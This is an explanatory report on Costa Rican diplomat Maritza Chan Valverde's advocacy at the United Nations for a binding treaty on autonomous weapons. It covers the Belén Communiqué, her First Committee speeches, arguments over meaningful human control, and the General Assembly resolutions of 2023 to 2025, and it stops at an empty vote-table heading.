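# Maritza Chan Valverde's First Committee advocacy for regulating autonomous weapons

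## Chan Valverde, Costa Rica and the UN bodies that discuss autonomous weapons

Maritza Chan Valverde is a Costa Rican diplomat who served as her country's ambassador to the United Nations in New York from August 2022 until her government replaced her in 2026. As ambassador, she argued for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, mainly in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude such a treaty by 2026. None existed by early December 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a conference in Geneva had ended two weeks earlier without a firm commitment to control the weapons.

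An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. For example, a drone patrolling a road where soldiers expect enemy tanks is remotely controlled if a pilot watches the video feed and decides when to fire, but autonomous if its own software matches a shape on the road to a stored description of a tank and attacks it. The people who launch the autonomous drone do not choose the specific target, and they may not know when it will attack or who will be nearby.

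Autonomous weapons were rare when Costa Rica took up the subject. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, a newspaper report from early 2023, mentions a single UN-documented use, by Turkish drones in Libya in 2020, and describes the drones' capacity for autonomy only as "fairly significant". By August 2026, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, described autonomous weapons as already deployed on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

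### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in two forums, which have very different rules. Much of the diplomacy Chan Valverde took part in makes sense only with those rules in mind.

Every UN member state has a seat and a vote in the First Committee. A draft resolution passes if more states vote for it than against it, so its opponents can be outvoted. It then goes to the full General Assembly. In 2022, the committee passed a draft on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons by 141 votes to 12, with 31 abstentions, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

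A resolution that passes, however, is a recommendation, and no state breaks the law by ignoring it. The wording reflects this. In a 2025 United Nations draft on autonomous weapons, the Assembly "underlines", "stresses" and "encourages". The most the Assembly can do by vote is start a negotiation among states that want a treaty, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

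The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva, can produce binding law directly. Its parties can add protocols, each of which binds the states that accept it. In a paper for governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) gives the example of Protocol IV, which banned blinding laser weapons before their use had become widespread. The ICRC wants states to do the same for autonomous weapons.

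But CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal that all the others support. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* (Just Security, March 2023), Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch blamed this rule for the lack of progress in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which had begun in 2014. The talks' last substantive result was a list of guiding principles in 2019, and since 2021 a handful of military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked proposals to start negotiating. The rule had the same effect in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a conference's final report, as Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

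Article 8 of the CCW allows talks on a new protocol to start even when consensus is blocked. As Stop Killer Robots describes the procedure, one or more states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for the protocol, and the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently 65 or more, a negotiating conference must follow, and states outside the CCW may attend.

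Treaty supporters disagree about how long to continue with the CCW talks in Geneva. Docherty and Wareham wanted to leave, pointing out that like-minded states had negotiated the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons outside the consensus system, in 15 months or less. The European Union took the other side in the First Committee in October 2023. Its representative called the CCW "the relevant forum" and said "we expect it to deliver results", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th meeting* (2023).

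Docherty and Wareham name India, Russia and the United States as the main opponents of a treaty. Any of the three can block a treaty in Geneva, but not one that began with a vote in New York. They would not have to join that treaty, though, and it would place no legal duty on the weapons of any country that stayed out.

### Chan Valverde's posts

Chan Valverde began her career writing speeches for Costa Rica's president from 1998 to 2002, then alternated between Washington and New York. According to her mission's biography, the United Nations' *Ambassador Maritza Chan*, she was Costa Rica's lead negotiator from 2010 to 2015 on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms. She returned to New York as deputy permanent representative in March 2020.

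Costa Rica appointed Maritza Chan Valverde as its permanent representative, or ambassador, to the UN on 15 August 2022, according to the official meeting record *Première Commission, 31e séance plénière* (United Nations, 2024). She was the first Costa Rican woman to hold the post since the country signed the UN Charter in 1945.

During 2022 and 2023 she was also vice-chair of a UN working group on conventional ammunition. The group wrote a "global framework" for keeping ammunition from exploding in storage or reaching criminals and armed groups, and adopted its report without a vote on 9 June 2023. Its German chair later thanked her before the First Committee for her work on "key aspects" of the text. The framework has 15 objectives and 85 measures, all political commitments without legal force. By the time Costa Rica's campaign on autonomous weapons got going, she had worked on both a binding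 arms treaty and the kind of non-binding agreement that opponents of new law tend to prefer.

On 6 June 2024 the First Committee elected Chan Valverde by acclamation to chair its 79th session, which ran from the autumn of 2024 into 2025. Only one woman had chaired it before, Mona Juul of Norway in 2006, when Juul was a deputy permanent representative. In her acceptance speech, Chan Valverde asked why the committee had chosen only two women in almost 80 years. She also told delegates to stop making cosmetic updates to their resolutions and start carrying them out. She did not mention autonomous weapons. She was still chair on 2 June 2025, when she opened the meeting to elect her successor (United Nations, *First Committee, 34th meeting*, 2025).

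A chair has to be impartial, so what she said as chair can't be taken as Costa Rica's position. The same is true of what she said in the same session while she and Spain's ambassador led consultations for the Assembly's president on a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on artificial intelligence.

### Why a country without an army took up the issue

Chan Valverde addressed the First Committee on 4 October 2022, seven weeks after her appointment. In the speech, printed in full in the United Nations' *First Committee, 3rd meeting* (2022), she mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor Costa Rica's lack of an army. The country abolished its army in 1948, which may partly explain its interest in weapons law, since a state that cannot defend itself by force has more reason than most to want rules.

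Most of it concerns gender. She argued that rules on weapons fail when they ignore how differently armed violence affects men and women, and she reviewed the year's UN meetings on cybersecurity, ammunition, small arms and nuclear weapons with that in mind. In one passage close to the later subject of autonomous weapons, she said governments should examine the gender norms that developers build into machine learning, knowingly or not, and assess what these could mean for military uses of artificial intelligence. The worry is that a system trained on skewed data will make skewed decisions about force.

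In the speech, she also addressed world military spending, which had passed $2 trillion in 2021. She called on the Security Council to carry out Article 26 of the UN Charter, which makes it responsible for planning the regulation of armaments so that as little as possible of the world's resources goes into them. Three years later, in *First Committee General Debate*, Chan-Valverde (2025) opened with the 2024 figure of $2.7 trillion and noted that it was more than 750 times the UN's regular budget.

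In October 2022 she also praised the nuclear ban treaty for including more women and civil society groups than most security negotiations do, and recommended it as a model for "other undertakings", without naming any. Still, that treaty came out of a General Assembly vote and went ahead without the nuclear powers, so the remark shows that Costa Rica was comfortable with negotiating this way before it brought autonomous weapons to the Assembly.

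Costa Rica's statement about autonomous weapons themselves comes from another official, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, the vice minister for multilateral affairs. Shortly before Costa Rica's own conference in February 2023, he told an international meeting that his government wanted a legally binding instrument. His reason was the delay, and Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted him as saying, "We cannot wait any longer." Talks in Geneva had gone on for nine years, and a small country with no weapons programme to protect had little to lose by trying elsewhere.

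### The joint statement of October 2022

On 21 October 2022, 70 states, including Costa Rica, signed a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the first of two steps toward a resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*, it was the first joint statement on the subject in the General Assembly, and the signatories were the largest cross-regional group yet in any UN discussion of it.

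The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) describes an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures", such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints, but does not call for a treaty. The signatories noted growing agreement on a two-part approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and regulate the others. They wanted people to remain accountable for decisions on the use of force, but acknowledged that states understand words like "control" and "judgement" differently.

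*Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by the British disarmament group Article 36, explains that the drafters deliberately left open whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only place to pursue it. This made room for countries that did not want a treaty. The United States signed, as did the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea, all of which Docherty and Wareham list among the heavy investors in military AI and related technologies. China, India, Israel and Russia did not sign. Because the signatories included the United States, the statement is weak evidence that governments were ready for new law, though it is good evidence that many were worried.

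Chan Valverde had no visible part in the statement, which Austria coordinated and the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Enough Bullets Made Each Year to Kill ‘Twice the Number of Planet’s*, does not list Costa Rica among the day's speakers. In the statement, the 70 states welcomed Costa Rica's plan to host a regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons.

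### The Belén conference and its communiqué

That conference took place on 23 and 24 February 2023 in La Ribera de Belén, near San José. The government organised it with FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican peace foundation. It was the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers, including Russia and the United States. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), came to press for a treaty. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) warned that unconstrained use of these weapons risked "the loss of control over the use of force".

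The participants ended by issuing the Belén Communiqué. Its central sentence, as Docherty and Wareham quote it, commits them to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations. The reasons given in the preamble are that human control must remain "meaningful" to keep war from becoming more dehumanised, and that both the individual and the state must be answerable when things go wrong.

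According to The Costa Rica News, the states also promised to work toward common positions for the negotiations and to keep cooperating with international organisations, academics and civil society. They agreed to continue their own discussions, aiming to develop recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

These are promises about diplomacy. The communiqué is not legally binding, and no government undertook to give up or limit a weapon. The states also did not say where the negotiations should happen or when they should begin, and Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) acknowledges that the text sets no roadmap. According to the same commentary, the communiqué was valuable because it made political work outside the CCW look normal and drew in Caribbean states that have no seat there.

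The number of states that supported the communiqué is slightly uncertain. Most accounts give the figure as 33, but Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, which repeats that figure, lists only 29 countries from the region as attendees. Either some governments endorsed the text without attending or one of the counts is wrong.

Fewer than half as many states backed the communiqué as the October statement, but its demand was much firmer. It was also firmer than two texts that had appeared a week earlier. On 16 February the United States had proposed a declaration of non-binding guidelines on military AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" on responsible military use, later listing 57 countries as supporters. Neither proposed new international law. Docherty and Wareham, who want a treaty, judged the Belén text "significantly stronger", which is plainly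 right on the question of legal force. The text was also easier to achieve because no big military power took part except as an observer.

Chan Valverde's part in the Belén conference is documented mainly by photographs. The one published with the Just Security article shows her and Guillermet-Fernández presenting the newly adopted communiqué, according to its caption, and Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) also pictures the two of them in its report on the conference. She was therefore one of the communiqué's public faces. The photographs don't show whether she negotiated any of the wording, so it would be wrong to credit her with the text. Her own work was in New York, and the phrase about "other multilateral forums" gave Costa Rica regional backing to take the matter there. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons later in 2023.

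## What she asked for: prohibitions, regulations and human control

Chan Valverde's main statements on autonomous weapons are short passages in three First Committee speeches, one from October 2023 and two from October 2025. In 2023 she asked other governments only to vote for a report. In 2025 she asked for a treaty and described the weapons it should cover in two different ways.

### From a report to a treaty

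Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André, raised the subject first in the autumn of 2023, in his 23 September speech to the General Assembly (*Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*, 2023). He called for new frameworks to govern cybersecurity, cybercrime and artificial intelligence, and announced that Costa Rica would join Austria and Mexico in submitting a draft resolution on autonomous weapons.

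Chan Valverde spoke next on 10 October, in the First Committee's general debate. Most of her speech was again about gender, and she raised autonomous weapons while discussing discrimination. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 8th meeting* (2023), she said that artificial intelligence too often discriminates against people whom society already marginalises, such as women, disabled people and people who are not white. Even when it works properly, she said, it can choose a target from only "a general profile", and nobody can write code for every variable in a battlefield or a city. She said that autonomous weapons follow their algorithms and have no sense of human morality or dignity.

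She then asked states to vote for the draft resolution and played it down, saying it "limits itself exclusively to requesting a report on States' views". She did not explicitly demand a treaty, but she came close by citing two texts that did: the Belén Communiqué and a joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross president. Connolly (2023) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the joint call urged states to "establish new international rules". Her approach was tactically sensible, since a government with doubts about a treaty could still vote for a report.

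Connolly, who works for Stop Killer Robots, described the speech as explaining why people must keep control over the use of force. That is a fair reading, but the phrase "human control" does not appear in the UN record of the speech.

In 2024, Costa Rica contributed to the Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons, apparently in a joint reply with Andorra, Argentina, Brazil and others. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1HS Study Guide* (2025), for students in a UN simulation, reprints the report's contents list, which names these countries together. Chan Valverde was chairing the First Committee that autumn, so she could not argue Costa Rica's case there.

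In her text for 8 October 2025, Chan-Valverde warned that time was running out to adopt a legally binding instrument. She wanted it to contain "prohibitions and regulations" for autonomous weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets without meaningful human control".

Two weeks later, in the debate on conventional weapons, Chan-Valverde (2025) called for binding instruments that prohibit "fully autonomous weapons systems" (*First Committee, Conventional Weapons*). She also called for rigorous export controls on dual-use technology (civilian products that armies can also use) and robust frameworks for transparency and accountability. Her reason was that decisions on lethal force "must never be delegated to algorithms". Her mission marked both texts "check against delivery", so what she said aloud may differ from them.

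Her colleague Alfredo Pizarro Campos used a third wording on 9 April 2026 in the UN Disarmament Commission, where states discuss disarmament but do not negotiate treaties. He said that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control" (Pizarro Campos, 2026, *Disarmament Commission*). He asked the commission to turn this requirement into principles that states could agree on.

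### The two-tier approach

"Prohibitions and regulations" refers to the two-tier approach, a treaty design that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The regulations might limit the types of target or the area or duration of an attack, or require that a person be able to call it off. By October 2023 the design had wide support. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in Geneva for two years, told the First Committee that the group had reached consensus on it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2023).

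States that agree on having two tiers still disagree about where to draw the line between them. For Switzerland and Italy, the banned weapons are those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Italy's representative described these as already "de facto prohibited", so this first tier would mostly restate existing law. The ICRC goes further and wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, as well as any that target people. The second ban would be new law, because it would apply even if a government could show that its weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly.

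On 8 October, Chan Valverde seemed to draw the line at meaningful human control. Read literally, her sentence applies both prohibitions and regulations to weapons that lack such control, which would leave some of those weapons legal. Most versions of this two-tier approach ban any weapon that lacks it. She most likely shortened a familiar formula to fit a general speech that also had to cover nuclear weapons, firearms and humanitarian aid.

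In the speech of 23 October, she called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but not for rules on less autonomous ones, unless the export controls and transparency frameworks count. The two speeches probably express the same position, since they are only 15 days apart, the ban in the second fits within the "prohibitions" of the first, and nothing in the second withdraws the call for regulation. But a diplomat who read only the second speech would reasonably think that Costa Rica wanted just a ban.

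The term "fully autonomous" is also riskier than "without meaningful human control" because states could define it too narrowly. In October 2023 China's representative told the committee that China would also support a treaty banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, if conditions were ripe and all parties had first agreed on a definition. If states defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that nobody can supervise or switch off, the ban might cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

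### What counts as human control

Governments use different adjectives for the human control they want. In the 2023 debates, Norway asked for "meaningful" control, Greece promised "effective" control over its own weapons, and the United Kingdom spoke of "context-appropriate" control. Some of this variety comes from translation. Haiti's delegate spoke in French, and the UN record gives the phrase as "meaningful human control", while Connolly quotes Haiti as wanting "significant human control". Chan Valverde's Spanish text uses *significativo*, which her mission translated as "meaningful".

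The British adjective changes the substance, because it lets the amount of control vary with the situation. States that agree on "meaningful" control can still disagree about what it requires. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike, while on a looser one it is enough for a commander to choose the type of target, the area and the time, provided that the commander can foresee what the weapon will do and stop it if things change. Chan Valverde did not say which she meant.

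The choice matters most for weapons that people supervise without approving each shot, as three examples show.

The first is a drone that strikes whatever matches a sensor profile, such as the heat and outline of a tank. Her 2023 remark about "a general profile" describes this weapon. Her wording on 8 October 2025 would have banned or regulated it, and her wording on 23 October would have banned it. Its owner could still object that a commander has meaningful control when sending it for 20 minutes over a desert known to contain only enemy tanks. Under the ICRC's test, the drone would be banned if its profile were that of a person, but it might be legal under restrictions if the profile were that of a tank and its effects were predictable.

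The second is a ship's defence gun that tracks incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. A missile may leave the crew only seconds, too few for someone to approve each burst. The gun can identify, select and engage targets, so its status under the 8 October wording depends on whether watching counts as meaningful control. Under the 23 October wording, the gun's supporters would say that a supervised gun is not fully autonomous and that shooting at a missile is not lethal force. The second argument fails if the gun mistakes an airliner for a missile. Most two-tier proposals would regulate such a gun rather than ban it, which seems right, since a ban would lead to sailors' deaths and protect few civilians. The rule that lethal decisions must never go to an algorithm is hard to reconcile with allowing the gun, unless the rule has an exception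 for missile defence.

The third is a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to approve each strike. Flying without a pilot does not make it an autonomous weapon in the relevant sense, and neither of Chan Valverde's wordings would normally cover it. The case is harder if the operator has five seconds per target and sees only a box that the software has labelled "combatant". A person still approves every strike, but in practice the software makes the decision. The word "meaningful" is meant to address this problem, as is Pizarro Campos's word "effective".

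Her speeches contain no equivalent of his other adjective, "verifiable", which is the hardest of the three to satisfy. The approval step in the third drone is a few lines of software. Its owner could remove them with an update, and an inspector would see no difference in the aircraft. Records of who approved each strike would help, but only if governments let outsiders read them, and few armies would do so willingly during a war. Chan Valverde's call for transparency and accountability is similar but weaker, because a government can be transparent by publishing its policy without letting anyone else check that it is followed.

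### Her reasons for a treaty

On 8 October 2025, Chan-Valverde argued that artificial intelligence makes it harder for people to keep control over life-and-death decisions and adds a new dimension to an arms race that was already under way. She also argued that military automation is advancing without adequate rules.

The first reason, which she had set out more fully in 2023, is partly moral and partly technical. She argued that a machine should not decide who dies because it has no sense of human dignity. This argument does not depend on how well the machine works. Her technical argument, that nobody can code for every variable in a battlefield or a city, is weaker than it looks, because developers now train software on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation, and the results keep improving. But the ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose machine-learning software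 writes its own rules, cannot be explained and might change how it works over time. A commander can't foresee what such a weapon will do, even if its average results are good.

In the same speech, Chan Valverde argued that piling up weapons creates distrust between states and leaves them no safer, and that agreements with verifiable limits could reduce military spending. Her reasoning is sound if the main competitors join such agreements, but if they stay out, the arms race gives them a reason to keep building weapons and their neighbours a reason to follow.

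The lack of rules is her strongest reason for urgency, as Pizarro Campos explained six months later: "Every capability deployed without a legal framework reduces the margin for negotiating one." A government that has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its soldiers to rely on them has much more to lose from a ban. In 2023, Norway had similarly urged states to act before the technology fully matured. Israel's representative instead argued that the talks should be cautious and measured because expectations of the technology could change over time. Waiting would probably produce better definitions, but by then the states with the most advanced weapons would have less reason to accept them.

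### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argued in 2023 that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons can reduce error. The United States made a milder version of this case to the First Committee on 23 October that year. According to the United Nations record, its representative supported measures to strengthen implementation of existing humanitarian law and said that autonomy and artificial intelligence can better protect civilians "when used lawfully and responsibly".

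The argument against a ban is serious. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who launches an autonomous drone into a crowded market breaks that law today. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes when they are tired, frightened or angry, and software is never any of these. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

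Treaty supporters have several answers. Greece's representative doubted that anyone could program a weapon in advance to apply concepts such as proportionality. If a tank is parked beside an apartment block, whether an attack is lawful depends on who is inside the building and on whether the tank is about to join a battle or has been out of fuel for a week. These facts may change after launch. Connolly reports that the ICRC told the committee it was difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could be used against a person without a significant risk of breaking the law. The ICRC said that states must "go beyond merely recalling existing legal frameworks" and agree on specific red lines.

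Other supporters object to autonomous weapons even though they accept that machines may one day follow the law. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the committee heard on 1 November 2023 that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal but never what is ethical. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

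The claim about error is a good reason to allow some autonomous weapons, such as the ship's gun, but not to reject all new rules. A two-tier treaty could regulate, rather than ban, weapons that prove more accurate than soldiers. Chan Valverde ruled that out when she said "never" in her speech of 23 October. Anyone who takes that position has to accept that a ban might sometimes lead to more deaths, and defend it on moral grounds.

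The claim that existing law is enough is weaker, because the law does not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon. One army could require approval for each strike and another could let its drones hunt for a day, and both could say they were complying. Opponents could also cite Costa Rica's own wording. Pizarro Campos said that humanitarian law already demands effective and verifiable human control, so they could ask why a treaty is needed. But he also said that artificial intelligence in weapons raises questions that international law has not yet answered. The two statements are consistent only if the law requires human control but leaves open the details, which a treaty would have to supply.

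### What the speeches leave undefined

Chan Valverde gave few details. She did not say whether the person in control must be the commander who launches the weapon or an operator who watches it, or how much that person must know about the target. It is also unclear whether her ban would stop governments from developing and owning fully autonomous weapons or only from using them. A ban on use alone would let armies stockpile the weapons and bring them out in an emergency.

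Her proposal for export controls is just as unspecific. She named no products and did not say whether she wanted a new system or a stricter version of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states already coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Small commercial drones, their cameras and the chips that recognise objects are all dual-use technology, which farmers and rescue services also buy. Export controls pose a difficulty for Costa Rica because it imports this technology. In April 2026 Pizarro Campos insisted that any framework must preserve developing countries' access to civilian applications. Rigorous controls can preserve that access only if exporters can distinguish civilian orders from military ones.

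Gaps like these are normal in speeches that last a few minutes, and a detailed proposal might have deterred governments that liked the general idea. Negotiators would still have to fill the gaps before any state could know what it was giving up.

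## The General Assembly resolutions that Costa Rica co-sponsored

Costa Rica co-sponsored three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, none of which opened treaty negotiations. The first grew out of a joint text with Austria and Mexico that Foreign Minister André announced in September 2023. He presented it as a follow-up to the Belén Communiqué, in which governments had promised to promote urgent negotiations on a treaty.

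### How a draft becomes a resolution

A government, usually working with a few others, writes a draft resolution and submits it to the First Committee. Other states can add their names as co-sponsors until the vote. Any state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, which lets it object to that paragraph and still support the rest. If the committee passes the draft, the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

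The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records the votes on the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons. On 1 November 2023, delegates voted on 11 of its paragraphs one at a time and kept them all, then adopted the whole text by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

The Assembly can direct UN staff and spend UN money. On the same day, for example, the committee passed a resolution on conventional ammunition that was expected to cost the UN's disarmament office about $2.1 million in 2025. The Assembly can also set its own agenda and call conferences, but it can only ask governments to act. To start treaty negotiations, it has to convene a conference for that purpose, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty.

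### Costa Rica's part in the first draft

Austria submitted the draft on 11 October 2023, the day after Chan Valverde asked the First Committee to support it. Costa Rica was one of 27 original sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), and 16 more states joined later. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) credits the text to "a cross-regional group of states" that held consultations in Geneva and New York, but does not name the group's members.

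Costa Rica was probably one of them. André announced the draft more than two weeks before Austria submitted it, and he named only two partners. In the preamble to the final text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly also acknowledged the "important contribution" of several meetings that year, including Costa Rica's conference near San José. Iran objected that a global document should not acknowledge regional events, and four states voted against the paragraph.

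There is good evidence that Costa Rica did more than sign on to the resolutions, but it does not show which sentences, if any, Costa Rican diplomats wrote. Austria led the work. Costa Rica was an early partner and one of 13 states that were original sponsors in all three years.

### Resolution 78/241 and the Secretary-General's report

In resolution 78/241, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, invite comments from international organisations, campaigners, scientists and industry, and report back in 2024. It also put autonomous weapons on the agenda for its next session.

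This was much less than Costa Rica and its neighbours had wanted. Stop Killer Robots (2023) lists two further regional statements from that year supporting treaty talks, one by 22 heads of state at an Ibero-American summit in March and one by Central American foreign ministers. A resolution calling for negotiations would have matched those statements, but it would have won fewer votes.

The United States cast one of those votes. Its representative told the committee that the time was not right to start negotiating a treaty, but supported the draft because the report could help the expert group in Geneva. She also said governments first had to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The United States and six allies had proposed draft articles in Geneva for that purpose.

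Russia voted against the draft as a whole but only abstained on the request for states' views. It opposed the paragraphs that invited outside organisations to comment and put the subject on the next year's agenda. South Africa supported the draft but abstained on the request for a report. Its representative said the report would be costly and that CCW parties had already made their views clear.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). Votes in favour fell from 164 in committee mostly because ten fewer states voted, but a few governments also changed their votes. Niger had opposed the draft in committee, and Madagascar and South Sudan had supported it, but Human Rights Watch (2024) lists all three as abstaining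 in the Assembly.

The Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, is dated 1 July 2024. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), it covers how states define the weapons, the risks and possible benefits they see, the discussions they have held, and what they think should happen next. It ends with the Secretary-General's observations and conclusions. The summary is "without prejudice to their individual positions", so no government can hold another to it. Costa Rica apparently contributed through a joint reply with several other states.

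Organisations outside government sent another 29 submissions. Stop Killer Robots reviewed these and found broad agreement on human control and on the need for a treaty. That agreement is weak evidence of what governments think, and Stop Killer Robots itself campaigns for a treaty. The report was useful because it gave diplomats in New York a document to discuss, and the sponsors built their next resolution on it.

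### Resolution 79/62 and Chan Valverde's two roles

In 2024, at the sponsors' request, the Assembly decided in resolution 79/62 to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 to discuss the report. All UN members could take part, as could the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies. The consultations were intended to "further the international community's understanding of the issues involved", as quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The resolution gave delegates no authority to negotiate.

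Costa Rica was again an original sponsor, one of 16 listed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and another 12 joined later. The First Committee passed the draft by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described the consultations as a way to advance slow-moving negotiations, but the Geneva talks, like the consultations, had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

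Chan Valverde chaired the committee that voted on this draft, which her own country had co-sponsored. A state keeps its policies when one of its diplomats becomes a chair. Under the Assembly's rules, the chair does not vote, but another member of the delegation can vote for the country.

A chair mainly controls the order of business. At the November 2023 meeting, the Lithuanian chair let a Colombian delegate make a statement that was due the day before. Russia's representative accepted this but complained that the chair should have consulted the other delegations first. A partisan chair could do such small favours for a draft's supporters. But delegations vote by pressing a button and the result appears on a board, so a chair could hardly have changed a result of 161 to 3.

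### The May 2025 consultations

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 96 participating states and described the event as the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons. After a briefing by the chair of the Geneva expert group and a presentation of the Secretary-General's report, delegates held sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics. Costa Rica gave a briefing in the final session, which covered regional conferences.

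Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that many states called for a treaty, and that most of them wanted it to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. The discussion went beyond the laws of war, which dominate the Geneva talks. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, reports that speakers raised the use of these weapons by police and border guards. Malawi's delegate warned of killing driven by hatred over skin colour, gender and race. Privacy International, a campaign group, asked where the data for such weapons would come from and whether the people it describes had agreed to its use. Some states and campaigners suggested that a treaty include help for victims and environmental clean-up.

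Delegates disagreed about how to respond to biased software. The UN's disarmament research institute proposed larger, more inclusive training data sets. Acheson, who wants a ban, objected that this would give armies and police even more information about people without their consent. Better data might reduce errors affecting groups that existing data sets cover poorly, but the moral objection to letting software choose human targets would remain.

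Chan Valverde spoke at the opening as chair of the First Committee. Both the UN's programme and the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) give her that title. Acheson attributes two remarks from the opening to Costa Rica or its ambassador, and they must be hers, since no other Costa Rican is listed as speaking there. She warned that humanity is in danger once machines become "arbiters of life and death", and said that algorithmic bias "risks encoding our worst human prejudices" into systems that would make life-and-death decisions.

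The second remark repeats the argument about discrimination that she had made for Costa Rica in 2023. Neither remark calls for a treaty, and the Assembly itself had expressed concern about these weapons in two resolutions. But a Russian diplomat would not have found the remarks neutral, because Russia argues that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people do.

Costa Rica took the floor separately in five later sessions. Acheson attributes several remarks from the meeting only to Costa Rica, including a warning that the time for preventive rules was running out faster than diplomacy was moving. The speaker list does not name the speakers in those sessions, so this report does not attribute the remarks to Chan Valverde personally. Costa Rica also co-hosted a reception on the first evening with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a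 treaty. Delegates who attended both the meeting and the reception would have seen how closely Chan Valverde's role as impartial chair overlapped with her country's advocacy.

### The 2025 resolution

By October 2025 Chan Valverde was no longer chair and could argue for Costa Rica again. The sponsors' new draft, A/C.1/80/L.41, came closer to addressing negotiations than either earlier text. Its third paragraph, printed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on CCW parties to work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the Geneva expert group was developing, "with a view to future negotiations". The elements are parts of a possible agreement, such as a definition of the weapons and a list of prohibitions. The group's chair had been collecting them in a "rolling text", a draft revised as the talks go on.

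The draft did not open negotiations, set a date or call a conference, and it left the next step to a body in which one state can block the rest. It encouraged "further exchanges" but did not provide for another round of consultations in New York. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations but not his 2026 deadline. The sponsors chose a much milder text than the one Amnesty International had requested at the May consultations, which would have established negotiations in 2026.

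Costa Rica was one of the draft resolution's 21 original sponsors, and 10 more states joined. The First Committee passed the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

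### How the votes changed

The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining. The last two rows give the positions of the United States and Russia in the committee.

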